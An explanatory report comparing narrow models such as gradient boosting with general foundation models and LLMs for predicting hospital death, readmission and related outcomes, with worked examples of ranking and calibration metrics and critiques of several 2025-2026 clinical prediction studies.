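# Narrow specialist models and general foundation models in high-stakes prediction

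## What counts as narrow or general, and how predictions are judged

A hospital ward that wants a risk-of-death score for each patient can train a model for this purpose alone, using a table of past patients' measurements and known outcomes. The usual method for such tables is gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the common packages). Alternatively, the ward can send each patient's record to a large language model (LLM), which people can ask in words to do almost any task, and ask how likely the patient is to die. The LLM was trained mainly on text, not on this ward's patients or for this question.

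Gradient boosting on the ward's records produces a narrow specialist model, built for one defined prediction task with a fixed kind of input and output. The LLM is a general foundation model, pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks. Banks have the same choice when they predict loan defaults, and so do engineering operators when they predict machine faults or electricity demand. They all want to know which kind of model is more accurate, which gives probabilities they can act on, and which fails in ways they can foresee. However, "general" has at least three meanings, and a model can be general in one sense and narrow in the others.

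### Three senses of "general"

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) classify AI systems by how they are trained. They call a system task-specific if it learns from examples that pair an input with the right answer for one task. A general-purpose system learns by self-supervision, for instance by filling in missing words in ordinary text, and ends up with an internal representation that people can reuse for tasks nobody had in mind. They still call such a model general-purpose if someone later tunes it to make a single prediction.

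Lawmakers often classify systems by their output, separating those that produce content from those that produce predictions. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU AI Act counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Models with a defined task, such as weather modelling, probably fall outside this category, according to a lawyers' summary, Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of this type to other tasks, such as finding where small molecules bind. A model with broad training and a restricted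 output can therefore count as narrow or general, depending on the definition used.

A system's autonomy is separate from its generality. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as one that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and interacts with its environment, with little or no human oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score autonomy and generality on separate scales. This seems right, since a driverless Waymo taxi, one of the systems they profile, acts on its own in traffic but does only one job, while an LLM in a chat window with no tools can write about anything but can't act beyond writing.

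The five systems below, which a hospital might consider, differ in how narrow or general they are. The third, a tabular foundation model, is pretrained on many tables and uses labelled example rows to make predictions on a new table without retraining.

| System | Breadth of training | Breadth of output | Freedom to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | One hospital's records, one outcome | One probability | None |
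| Clinical language model, fine-tuned to predict death | Wide medical text, then labelled notes | One probability | None |
| Tabular foundation model | Many tables, often synthetic | One prediction per row, for whichever column the user picks | None |
| LLM made to return one probability | Very wide text | One probability, though the same model could write anything | None |
| General agent | Very wide text | Open-ended | Reads files, orders tests, sends messages, as far as its tools allow |

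In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) get a single probability from an LLM without having it write any text. They put the patient's record and a yes/no question into the input, attach a letter to each possible answer, and read the scores that the model computes for those letters as the next piece of text. If the score is *a* for yes and *b* for no, the probability of yes is e^a / (e^a + e^b), apart from some rescaling.

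By Relins and Birks's (2026) argument, an LLM is still not narrow when its only output is a patient's probability of death. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, they write about policing and argue that every tool built on a general-purpose model inherits the model's properties, though tailored packaging can make the tool look purpose-built. They are right about training, because wrapping a form around a model doesn't change what it learned. But one of their main worries is that nobody can measure an error rate for open-ended text, and that worry mostly goes away when the only output is a probability that the ward can check against who died.

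### Ways of using a pretrained model

A foundation model has no single accuracy on a task, because people can put it to the task in several ways.

Zero-shot use means that the model gets no training examples from the task, only the new patient and the question. The term covers more than one procedure. In *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), the model takes a sequence of hospital events and generates 20 possible continuations of the patient's stay. The estimated risk of death is the share of completed continuations that end in death. If all 20 are completed, the estimate can only be a multiple of 5%.

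Users can also place labelled examples in the input, such as a few past patients with their outcomes, before the new patient's data. The model's weights do not change. This is often called few-shot prompting or in-context learning. Tabular foundation models normally work this way, with the ward's table of past patients as the examples. *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction* (2026) compares tabular and language foundation models used this way.

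A third option keeps the pretrained model frozen and trains a small model on its output. In *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) use a pretrained model to turn each patient's history into 768 numbers, then fit a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) to those numbers. This method, called linear probing, takes little compute, but the regression can only use the information those numbers contain.

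Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model's weights by training it more on examples of the target task. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) covers full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and two lighter methods: LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices, and prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors that steer the model.

A headline such as "gradient boosting beats the LLM" means little without knowing which of these the researchers used. If the LLM worked zero-shot and the boosted trees were trained on 50,000 local patients, the result is relevant to a ward with 50,000 labelled records but not to a new clinic with none. It also doesn't show how well the LLM would have done with the same labels. Pretraining can also unfairly favour the LLM if the test cases were in the pretraining data.

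Small differences in how an LLM is used also matter, and a single figure for "the LLM" would hide them. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, point out that replacing a zero-shot prompt with one that includes similar past patients usually changes the wording of the question, the presence of labelled examples, and their similarity to the new patient all at once. To separate these effects, they ran one LLM on the same cancer patients with two zero-shot wordings, with five random past patients, with five similar patients, and with five similar patients with shuffled outcomes. They also trained a probe on the model's internal numbers.

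### Ranking and probability

Suppose two models score the same ten patients, of whom two die. The numbers here are invented.

| Patient | Model A | Model B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% | Died |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | Lived |
| 3 | 40% | 85% | Died |
| 4 | 25% | 80% | Lived |
| 5 | 15% | 75% | Lived |
| 6 | 5% | 60% | Lived |
| 7 | 4% | 55% | Lived |
| 8 | 3% | 50% | Lived |
| 9 | 2% | 45% | Lived |
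| 10 | 1% | 40% | Lived |

Both models rank the patients in the same order. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only that ranking. It is the chance that a random patient who died has a higher score than a random patient who lived, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect order gives 1. Two deaths and eight survivors make 16 pairs. Only one pair is in the wrong order, with patient 3 scored below patient 2, so AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94, for both models. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) show in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every probability by 100 leaves AUROC unchanged.

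AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, also depends only on the order. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, and recall is the share of deaths that the flags catch. People often compute AUPRC as average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each death on the ranked list. Precision is 1 at patient 1 and 2/3 at patient 3, so the average is 0.83 for both models. In a large group, a random ranking has an AUPRC roughly equal to the death rate, so AUPRC values from hospitals with different death rates aren't comparable.

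Many researchers prefer AUPRC when the event is rare because it focuses on the patients a model flags and is not inflated by the many survivors who are easy to classify. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that rarity alone does not justify this preference. Correcting the order of two neighbouring patients in the risk ranking improves AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but improves AUPRC more near the top. AUPRC therefore suits a ward choosing patients for three intensive-care beds, but is much less suitable where the main concern is missing dying patients whom the model ranks low.

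The two models differ in calibration. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that of the patients with a stated risk of 20%, about 20% die. Model A's probabilities add up to 2.15 expected deaths and Model B's to 6.75, while two patients actually died. If the ward sends a senior doctor to everyone at 30% or above, Model A picks out three patients, including both who die, and Model B picks out all ten. Recalibration, a correction fitted to local outcomes, could fix Model B's probabilities because the model ranks the patients well, but until then they are no use for this decision.

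Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the mismatch. Sort the predictions into groups, take the gap between average stated probability and observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (group size / N) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

With patients 1 to 5 in one group and 6 to 10 in the other, Model A has gaps of 0 and 0.03, for an ECE of 0.015. Model B has gaps of 0.45 and 0.50, for an ECE of 0.475. If each patient is placed in a separate group, Model A's ECE rises to 0.195 even though its predictions haven't changed, so an ECE is hard to interpret without its grouping method and a decent number of patients per group. ECE also doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low. Van Calster and colleagues recommend looking at the whole calibration plot of stated risk against observed frequency, because a model's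 predictions can be too high for some patients and too low for others.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the probability and the outcome, where death counts as 1 and survival as 0:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. Model A scores 0.079 and Model B 0.331. Giving every patient the overall death rate of 20% would score 0.16, so Model B does worse than a rule that uses no information about individual patients, even though its ranking is excellent. A forecaster can't expect to improve the Brier score by reporting anything other than the true probability. But the score depends on both ranking and calibration, so a better score doesn't by itself mean better calibration.

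### Whether failures can be foreseen

All of these measures are averages over patients, and two models with equal averages can fail in very different cases. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%. One gets worse as the road gets more winding, another gets worse as fog thickens, and two have failures that follow no simple pattern. A passenger can stay home in fog but can't plan around scattered failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows a maxim from safety engineering that a system failing in expected ways is preferable to one failing rarely but unpredictably. Expected failures at least let an operator arrange for a person to step in, though a system with unpredictable failures can still be preferable if they are rare enough.

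Failure predictability means how well one can say beforehand where, how often and in which direction a model will be wrong. For the ward it comes down to four questions:

1. Does the ward know the error rate for this use?
2. Does it know in which direction the errors fall?
3. Does it know the bad regions, the kinds of patient or circumstance in which the model does much worse?
4. Can staff notice a failure when it happens?

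The hardest part of the first question to satisfy is "for this use". Testing a model on held-out patients from the hospital that supplied its training data measures its error rate at that hospital in those years. Another site may have older patients, different laboratory codes or a new admission policy. Such a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift, and the original error rate may no longer hold after one. This is why it is useful to test a model on patients from the place where it will be used.

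Predicted risks that are too high cause too many alarms, which waste doctors' time and lead them to ignore later ones, while risks that are too low leave dying patients without a visit. The ratio of observed to expected deaths is a first check on the direction of error. A ratio below 1 means that the predicted risks are too high overall. Model B's ratio is 2/6.75, or about 0.3.

The third question needs results for each group because an overall ratio can look fine while the model fails badly for some patients, such as those on dialysis. Developers can also train a second model to predict where the first will fail, and withhold the first model's predictions in those cases. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reviews this approach among others. A simpler version withholds the predictions with the lowest confidence, but it works only if less confident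 predictions are wrong more often, which also has to be tested.

The fourth question is hard to answer when predictions are probabilities. If a patient with a stated risk of 5% dies, the model may not have made a mistake, since about one in twenty such patients is expected to die. Errors show up only across many patients, once their outcomes are known, and treatment will have changed some of those outcomes. If an alarm helps save a patient, the records make it look like a false alarm. A general agent can also make other kinds of errors, such as ordering the wrong test, which a nurse might catch within a minute or nobody might catch.

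Answers to the four questions can serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

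## Predicting death and readmission from hospital records

Hospital records come in two forms. Structured records hold blood pressures, laboratory values, ages and diagnosis codes, each in its own column. Clinical notes are free text, such as a doctor's account of a new patient or the summary written at discharge. Gradient boosting works on structured records, while language models work on notes and on structured records that have been converted to text.

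The common view used to be that LLMs predict patients' outcomes worse than models trained at the hospital. A 2025 paper by Brown, Yan and colleagues stated this view in its title, *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*. Two studies from spring 2026 reached seemingly opposite conclusions. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that zero-shot LLMs beat fine-tuned clinical language models at reading notes. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a small language model fine-tuned on one hospital's notes beat LLMs hundreds of times its size.

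The two studies' results conflict most on readmission, meaning a return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Both groups multiply AUROC by 100, so guessing scores 50. The best zero-shot LLM scores 87.6 in the first study, while none scores above 71.7 in the second.

### Reading notes without training examples

Zhu and colleagues tested 15 LLMs, 11 conventional methods and five BERT-type models. BERT is an older, smaller kind of language model that converts text into numbers but doesn't generate text. Users normally fine-tune it to return one probability. The strongest of the five, GatorTron, has 345 million parameters and was trained on clinical notes, medical papers and Wikipedia. Its training makes it a foundation model, and only its output is narrow.

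The notes come from MIMIC, a research database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers fine-tuned the BERT models on 8,750 patients and tested every model on the same 200 patients. They prompted the zero-shot LLMs to reason step by step and then give a probability.

An earlier version of the study, which Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2024) first posted as a preprint and later updated, gives the scores for discharge summaries with their standard deviations:

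| Model | Death, AUROC | Death, AUPRC | Readmission, AUROC | Readmission, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron, fine-tuned | 91.5 ± 3.4 | 71.4 ± 8.8 | 76.0 ± 4.3 | 59.0 ± 6.9 |
| o3-mini-high (OpenAI) | 97.5 ± 1.0 | 71.7 ± 10.3 | 87.6 ± 3.3 | 75.5 ± 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.1 ± 1.1 | 65.2 ± 10.4 | 87.3 ± 3.4 | 78.5 ± 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.6 ± 1.1 | 69.6 ± 10.1 | 58.2 ± 6.2 | 56.3 ± 6.5 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 94.0 ± 2.0 | 58.0 ± 10.0 | 75.9 ± 5.5 | 66.4 ± 6.7 |
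| Gemma-3-4B (Google) | 96.6 ± 1.3 | 69.0 ± 9.3 | 85.2 ± 3.9 | 71.5 ± 5.8 |

Newer models barely change the results. In the 2026 version, DeepSeek-V3.1 scores 97.9 for predicting death, and GPT-5 scores 97.6 for death and 86.3 for readmission.

The LLMs' lead on the mortality task is less impressive than it looks, since GatorTron ties with the best LLM by AUPRC. More importantly, doctors write discharge summaries after the patient has died or recovered, so the task isn't prediction. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and call it document classification. They deleted words such as "expired" and "deceased", but a summary can still indicate that the patient died by describing the withdrawal of treatment or a last meeting with the family.

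They therefore added a harder test, using only notes from the first 24 hours of a stay. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.8, GPT-5 89.8 and GatorTron 88.0. This is the result that matters to a ward, and the gap is small. Only 20 of the 200 test patients died, so a single death that a model did not expect can lower its score by up to 5 points, which is more than DeepSeek-R1's 2.8-point lead over GatorTron. DeepSeek-R1 was also the best of many LLMs, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck.

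Several of the BERT models, including GatorTron, had an advantage on the 24-hour notes because they were pretrained on notes from the same database, MIMIC-III. But the researchers cut the text to 512 tokens (word pieces) for every fine-tuned model and allowed the LLMs 8,192. Discharge summaries usually run well past 512 tokens and tend to describe the patient's condition on leaving near the end, so some of the LLMs' lead on these summaries may come from having the whole document as input.

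An LLM given no labelled patients at least matched a clinical model fine-tuned on 8,750. This is useful for a hospital with no labels, even if the LLM isn't better.

### Structured records and the ten-patient condition

On structured records, Zhu and colleagues gave the models up to seven days of 17 measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. Conventional models trained either on all 8,750 patients or on just ten, five with the outcome and five without. The ten-patient condition is meant to be a fair match for an LLM that has had no local training. These are some of the scores from the preprint:

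| Model | Labelled patients | Death, AUROC | Readmission, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaCare, a neural network for patient time series | 8,750 | 94.3 ± 3.5 | 82.3 ± 3.8 |
| AdaCare | 10 | 80.0 ± 6.3 | 64.4 ± 4.8 |
| CatBoost (gradient boosting) | 8,750 | 71.2 ± 6.7 | 61.8 ± 4.8 |
| CatBoost | 10 | 62.2 ± 7.4 | 52.3 ± 5.4 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | None | 77.0 ± 6.6 | 59.2 ± 5.5 |
| GPT-4o, fuller prompt | Example cases in the prompt | 86.0 ± 3.9 | 62.7 ± 4.9 |

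The specialist network performs clearly better when data are ample. With ten patients, GPT-4o scores higher at predicting death, 86.0 to 80.0. The researchers conclude that LLMs often surpass conventional models when data are scarce, which may be true, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

The ± figures are standard deviations from randomly redrawing the 200 test patients 100 times. A 6-point lead is about the size of the ± figure on AdaCare's score alone. Testing both models on the same patients cancels some of the random variation, but probably not enough to show which is better. The ± figures also leave out variation from the choice of the ten training patients. Two standard networks of similar design, GRU and LSTM, score within a point of each other after full training, but 75.0 and 56.4 with ten patients. A decision tree scored higher with ten patients than with 8,750.

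The researchers call GPT-4o's score of 86.0 zero-shot, but it isn't in the usual sense, because the prompt contained example cases. Without them, GPT-4o scored 76.2 on the same prompt, below AdaCare with ten patients.

A training set of ten patients, half of whom died, is also unusual. About 8.5% of the test patients died, so a clinic that has seen five deaths has probably also seen more than 50 survivors, and could train on them. Some datasets really are small, however. Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, cite rare diseases and mid-stage drug trials, where a model would have to learn from a few tens of patients instead of the usual hundreds or thousands. They compare two LLMs with conventional methods on three recent clinical datasets.

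With full data, CatBoost scored strangely low, about 20 points below even a plain recurrent network on the same patients. This suggests that the trees received the time series in a form that didn't suit them, so GPT-4o's win over a fully trained CatBoost is weak evidence about gradient boosting on well-prepared tables. CatBoost can do well with very few training patients when a few laboratory values nearly determine the outcome. For example, on a second dataset, of Covid-19 patients from Tongji Hospital in China, it scored 99.4 for death with only ten training patients, and GPT-4o scored 96.8 at best.

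Ward staff would also want to know how many false alarms to expect. Five clinicians reviewed 100 cases chosen at random from notes and structured records, each with a prediction by the best LLM for its task. The LLMs predicted the bad outcome for 75 of the 100 patients. It happened to 15 of those 75 and to one other patient, so there were 60 false alarms and one miss. The LLMs' predictions ran too high, like those of the invented Model B above. Zhu and colleagues scored the yes/no tasks by AUROC and AUPRC, which can't detect this. They attribute misses to flawed reasoning and false alarms mainly to made-up or mistaken facts, but they had only one miss to examine, and the clinicians found factual errors in only 28% of the false alarms.

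### A hospital that trained its own language model

Jiang and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, built a family of language models called Lang1 from scratch. They pretrained the models on 80 billion tokens of the hospital's own notes and 627 billion tokens of internet text, then fine-tuned them on labelled notes. The main version has 1 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

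The ReMedE benchmark has 668,331 notes and five prediction tasks: readmission, death in hospital, length of stay, a chronic illness score, and whether the insurer will refuse the claim. The fine-tuning notes for most tasks date from 2013 to 2021 and the test notes from 2024, so every model makes predictions for patients from after its training, as it would in use. The 2024 readmission test has 97,586 notes.

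Without fine-tuning, the models did badly on every task except predicting death. The first version of the paper by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gives a range of 36.6 to 71.7 for the other four tasks. The best zero-shot model was DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and averaged 72.5 over all five tasks. It scored 94.2 for death, compared with 95.9 for the fine-tuned Lang1. Lang1 averaged 85.2 over the five tasks, compared with 80.5 for a fine-tuned general model with 70 billion parameters.

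The claim that Lang1 beats fine-tuned models up to 70 times larger comes from this last comparison, which was uneven. The researchers updated every weight of Lang1, but the 70-billion-parameter model was too big to train that way on their hardware, so they used LoRA on only part of the network. The result shows what a hospital can get from a large model on a single server, but it doesn't show that a large general model would still lose if all its weights were updated.

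The scores for Llama 3.2 1B, a general model of the same size as Lang1, are more informative. The 2026 version gives its average after fine-tuning as 72.4, almost 13 points behind. That figure seems to belong to a Llama trained on all five tasks at once, which suited it badly. When Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned it on one task at a time, it came much closer:

| Task | Lang1, no labels | Lang1, fine-tuned | Llama, no labels | Llama, fine-tuned |
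|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 48 | 77 | 56 | 72 |
| Death in hospital | 56 | 96 | 62 | 95 |
| Length of stay | 55 | 77 | 49 | 73 |
| Chronic illness score | 54 | 90 | 52 | 88 |
| Insurance denial | 43 | 87 | 38 | 85 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on labeled examples, which raised Llama's scores by 16 to 47 points depending on the task. Pretraining on NYU's notes added another 1 to 5. When fine-tuned for one task at a time, this small general model averages about 83, higher than the 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA.

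Pretraining on 80 billion tokens of hospital notes didn't teach Lang1 to predict what happens to patients. Predicting the next word of a clinical note teaches a model the abbreviations, which drugs go with which diseases, and how doctors describe someone frail. But a discharge note ends before the patient comes back, so the model can predict every word of it without learning who will return. Jiang and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and they tracked the models during pretraining to check it. Scores on reading-comprehension questions rose as training went on, while AUROC on the hospital tasks stayed at or below chance. Training the model to follow general instructions didn't help, so trouble following the question wasn't the only problem.

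Pretraining helped Lang1 learn more from each labelled example. With only 100 labelled discharge notes, Lang1 beat a Llama model trained further on published biomedical text by 17.9 points on readmission. With all 362,259 labelled notes, a pretrained Lang1 still beat one that started from random weights, but by only 4.7 points. A pretrained model has already learned the language of the notes, so it has to learn only which patterns go with readmission, and it can learn much of that from a few examples.

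Fine-tuning therefore needed fewer labels, but the total cost was not necessarily lower. Pretraining took about 30 days on 64 high-end chips, which the researchers price at $180,000, and used more than 400 times as many tokens as the largest fine-tuning run. A hospital with hundreds of thousands of labelled notes and one task in mind would get most of the benefit by fine-tuning a free general model.

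The researchers also overstate their finding when they write that clinical prediction doesn't emerge from pretraining. That fits the models with 1 or 7 billion parameters, but DeepSeek-R1, which is much larger, scored 94.2 for death and between 60 and 71 on the other tasks without any labels from NYU, so it does have some predictive ability. They suggest that death is the exception because medical papers and case reports describe its warning signs so often.

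The fine-tuned Lang1 was also well calibrated on all five tasks. However, its readmission scores were lowest for patients aged 85 to 90, and they fell as the time between the training notes and the later test notes increased.

### Why the readmission scores differ

Both groups tested DeepSeek-R1 and got similar results. For death, it scored 90.8 on first-day notes in Boston and 94.2 on admission notes in New York. For readmission, it scored 58.2 in the preprint of the Boston study and between 60.4 and 71.1 in New York. The groups' overall findings differ because most of the other LLMs tested in Boston did far better on readmission, and because the two groups set up the task differently.

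| | Boston test | New York test |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Discharge summary | Discharge note |
| Patients | Intensive care | All wards, without rehabilitation, dialysis and palliative care |
| What counts as readmission | Return, or death, within 30 days | Return within 30 days |
| Share of patients who count | 26.5% | 11.3% |
| Size of test | 200 patients | 97,586 notes |
| How the LLM answers | Reasons, then gives a number | Scores for the letters A and B |

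The definition of readmission probably matters most. Zhu and colleagues count a death within 30 days of discharge as a readmission. They used the same 200 patients for both tasks, and 17 of them died in hospital. These 17 could not be readmitted, but the published counts still include all 200 patients, 53 as readmitted and 147 as not readmitted. If the 17 were counted as readmitted under the rule about deaths, they make up almost a third of that group, and an LLM can easily spot their deaths in the summary.

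That would raise the scores a lot. Suppose a model ranks all 17 deaths at the top and manages an AUROC of only 70 for the other 36 readmitted patients. Its overall score is

(17 × 100 + 36 × 70) / 53 ≈ 80.

A model that is mediocre at predicting readmission would look good. DeepSeek-R1's scores fit this explanation. Its AUROC of 58 is close to guessing, but its AUPRC of 56 is about twice what guessing would give, as happens when a model puts one obvious group of positives at the top and ranks the rest badly. The explanation is still a guess about how the researchers labelled the data, and it can't explain everything, because o3-mini-high would still need about 82 on the patients who left alive to reach 87.6 overall.

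Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned Lang1 on readmissions from MIMIC-III, an older set of records from the same Boston hospital. Only 6% of cases in that dataset count as readmissions, and Lang1 scored 67.7. Boston's patients are therefore not easier to predict in general, and the score can depend more on which patients are included and how readmission is defined than on which model is used.

The type of note explains little of the difference in readmission results, since both groups used notes written at discharge. It matters more for death, because the Boston summaries were written after the outcome and the New York notes before it. Hints in the text are probably part of the explanation. Zhu and colleagues deleted the word "readmitted", but a summary may still mention a planned return for surgery. Neither group measured how much such hints improve predictions.

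The LLMs may also have scored higher on the Boston data because some of it was in their training data. Researchers anywhere can request access to MIMIC, the Boston dataset, whereas NYU's notes never left the hospital. But DeepSeek-R1 scored higher at predicting death on NYU's notes than on MIMIC, so a model can score well without having memorised the records. It remains unclear whether memorisation raised the readmission scores.

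Chance can't account for the gap between the two studies. In the Boston study, o3-mini-high's score has a standard deviation of 3.3 points and is 16 points above the best score in the New York study. The small test set does, however, make it hard to rank the models within the Boston study.

The age of the models doesn't explain much either. Gemma-3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 85.2 on the Boston readmissions, while the newer and far larger GPT-5 scored 86.3. When a 4-billion-parameter model does that well without any examples, the answer is probably easy to find in the text. But Jiang and colleagues didn't test GPT-5 or o3-mini-high, and much stronger LLMs have come out since, so the 71.7 on the New York notes shows what earlier LLMs could do, and current ones might score higher.

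The way the researchers collected answers seems to have hurt GPT-4o in New York, where it averaged only 59.5. They couldn't see GPT-4o's internal scores, so they asked it each question ten times and used the share of "yes" answers as the probability. For a rare event such as death, most patients tie at 0 out of 10. If every survivor and half of those who die get that score, the AUROC is 75, however well the model could have ranked the tied patients. The researchers also tested GPT-4o on at most 1,000 patients for most tasks, of whom only about 18 would have died. The zero-shot models in New York scored about the same with whole notes as with only the first 512 tokens.

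### Data type, labels and local practice

How well an LLM predicts depends heavily on the kind of data it is given, even for the same patients. GPT-5 scored 86.3 for readmission from Boston discharge summaries, 65.7 from structured measurements and 73.8 from both together, so adding measurements to the summaries lowered its score. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern for death and think the extra numbers interfere with the model's use of the helpful text. A trained network that combined both kinds of data scored 95.6 for death, slightly higher than AdaCare's 94.3 from measurements alone.

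Researchers are now looking for better ways to combine the two. *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues, 2026) treats the LLM as a single learner for notes and measurements. In *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026) use an LLM to turn an emergency department's notes and measurements into a structured summary of how ill the patient is, and a second stage works from that summary. They tried this at two medical centres, for patients who return to the emergency department and need admission. Dividing the work this way seems sensible because it uses the LLM for reading, which it does well without labelled data.

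Notes are worth using even for a hospital that wants a narrow model. NYUTron, an earlier BERT-type model from NYU with 109 million parameters, was pretrained on the hospital's notes and beat established models based on structured data by 5 to 15 points. Jiang and colleagues report that Lang1 is only slightly more accurate on average than NYUTron, though a single Lang1 model can handle all five tasks. Despite its losses in Boston, the BERT design comes close to the best model in the New York study when it has local notes in pretraining and hundreds of thousands of labels.

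Whether an LLM or a locally trained model predicts better depends heavily on the number of labels, but nobody has found the number at which the trained model overtakes the LLM. On structured records, Zhu and colleagues tested conventional models with ten patients and with 8,750, but nothing in between. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of labelled notes from 100 to 362,259, but compared only small language models across that range. A ward with no labels should start with an LLM, and one with many thousands should train or fine-tune its own model. Neither study clearly shows which is better for a ward with 500 labelled patients, so that ward would have to run the comparison itself.

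The LLMs fall furthest behind on tasks that depend on local practice. Fine-tuned Lang1 beat the best zero-shot model by 1.7 points on death and by 23.7 on insurance denial. People die of organ failure in much the same way everywhere, and medical literature describes it at length. Insurance denials depend on the insurer's contract with the hospital, its current rules and how the staff fill in the forms, which an LLM has little chance to learn from public text. Readmission falls between the two, since it depends on the illness but also on who can care for the patient at home and how readily the hospital takes people back.

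The labels don't always have to come from the same hospital. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Lang1 on New York patients and tested it in Boston, where its AUROC was 83.7 for death and 66.4 for readmission. Fine-tuning on Boston patients gave 85.5 and 67.7. For these tasks, having labels at all mattered much more than having local ones. They didn't repeat the experiment for insurance denial, where labels from another hospital would probably help least. Even with a similar AUROC, the New York model might need recalibration before a Boston hospital could act on its probabilities.

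## Fitting a general model's risk estimates to one hospital

A ward with 500 labelled patients can keep an LLM's ranking of patients and use the labels only to correct the probabilities, instead of training its own model or using the LLM unmodified. Lee and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with MedJev, the model that returns a probability without writing any text.

MedJev began as Qwen3.5-9B, a general LLM with 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The OpenJev project fine-tuned it to imitate Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe released on 15 September 2026. Lee and colleagues then trained it further on hospital notes. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) defines models like Jev as ones that take a situation, a question and a fixed list of options, and return a probability for each option. MedJev is therefore general in its training, but it can only output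 these probabilities and can't act.

### One probability in one pass

MedJev is given a patient's age, past diagnoses, latest laboratory values and drugs as of 24 hours after admission, and is asked whether the patient will die before discharge. An LLM normally writes its answer one token at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the network. MedJev needs only the scores for the yes and no letters, which a single pass produces, so an answer takes about two seconds.

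The two scores give a probability *p*, which the software rescales slightly:

p_yes = sigmoid(logit(p) / 1.0748 + 0)

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, and the sigmoid function turns log-odds back into a probability. The constants 1.0748 and 0 are the same for every hospital and every outcome.

The test patients come from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. XGBoost trained on up to 1,000 labelled cases per outcome:

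| Outcome | How common | AUROC, MedJev | AUROC, XGBoost | ECE, MedJev | ECE, MedJev recalibrated | ECE, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 2.6% | 0.926 | 0.902 | 0.286 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Stay over 7 days | 22.9% | 0.688 | 0.719 | 0.191 | 0.027 | 0.059 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 20.5% | 0.671 | 0.684 | 0.272 | 0.024 | 0.046 |
| Admission, predicted at emergency triage | 37.9% | 0.745 | 0.809 | 0.147 | 0.041 | 0.042 |

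The two models roughly tie on predicting death, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.054 in MedJev's favour to 0.006 in XGBoost's. XGBoost also had few deaths to learn from. At this hospital's death rate, 1,000 admissions include about 22 deaths, and Lee and colleagues could have used more than 265,000 admissions. XGBoost is clearly better on triage admission, which fits the New York study, where LLMs did worst on outcomes that depend on local practice.

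MedJev's probabilities of death are far too high, averaging 31.2% when 2.6% of the patients died. The ECE of 0.286 equals the difference between these numbers, so no group of predictions was too low on average. The smaller Qwen3.5-2B is better calibrated for death, with an ECE of 0.02, but it is worse at ranking patients by risk, with an AUROC of 0.711.

### Why the probabilities miss the local rate

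The input describes one patient and doesn't include the hospital's death rate, which depends on whom the hospital admits and when it transfers people elsewhere. A gradient boosting model learns this rate from its training labels, because predicting an average risk of 31% for patients who die 2.6% of the time would fit those labels badly. An LLM without labels can use only what its training text implies about such patients.

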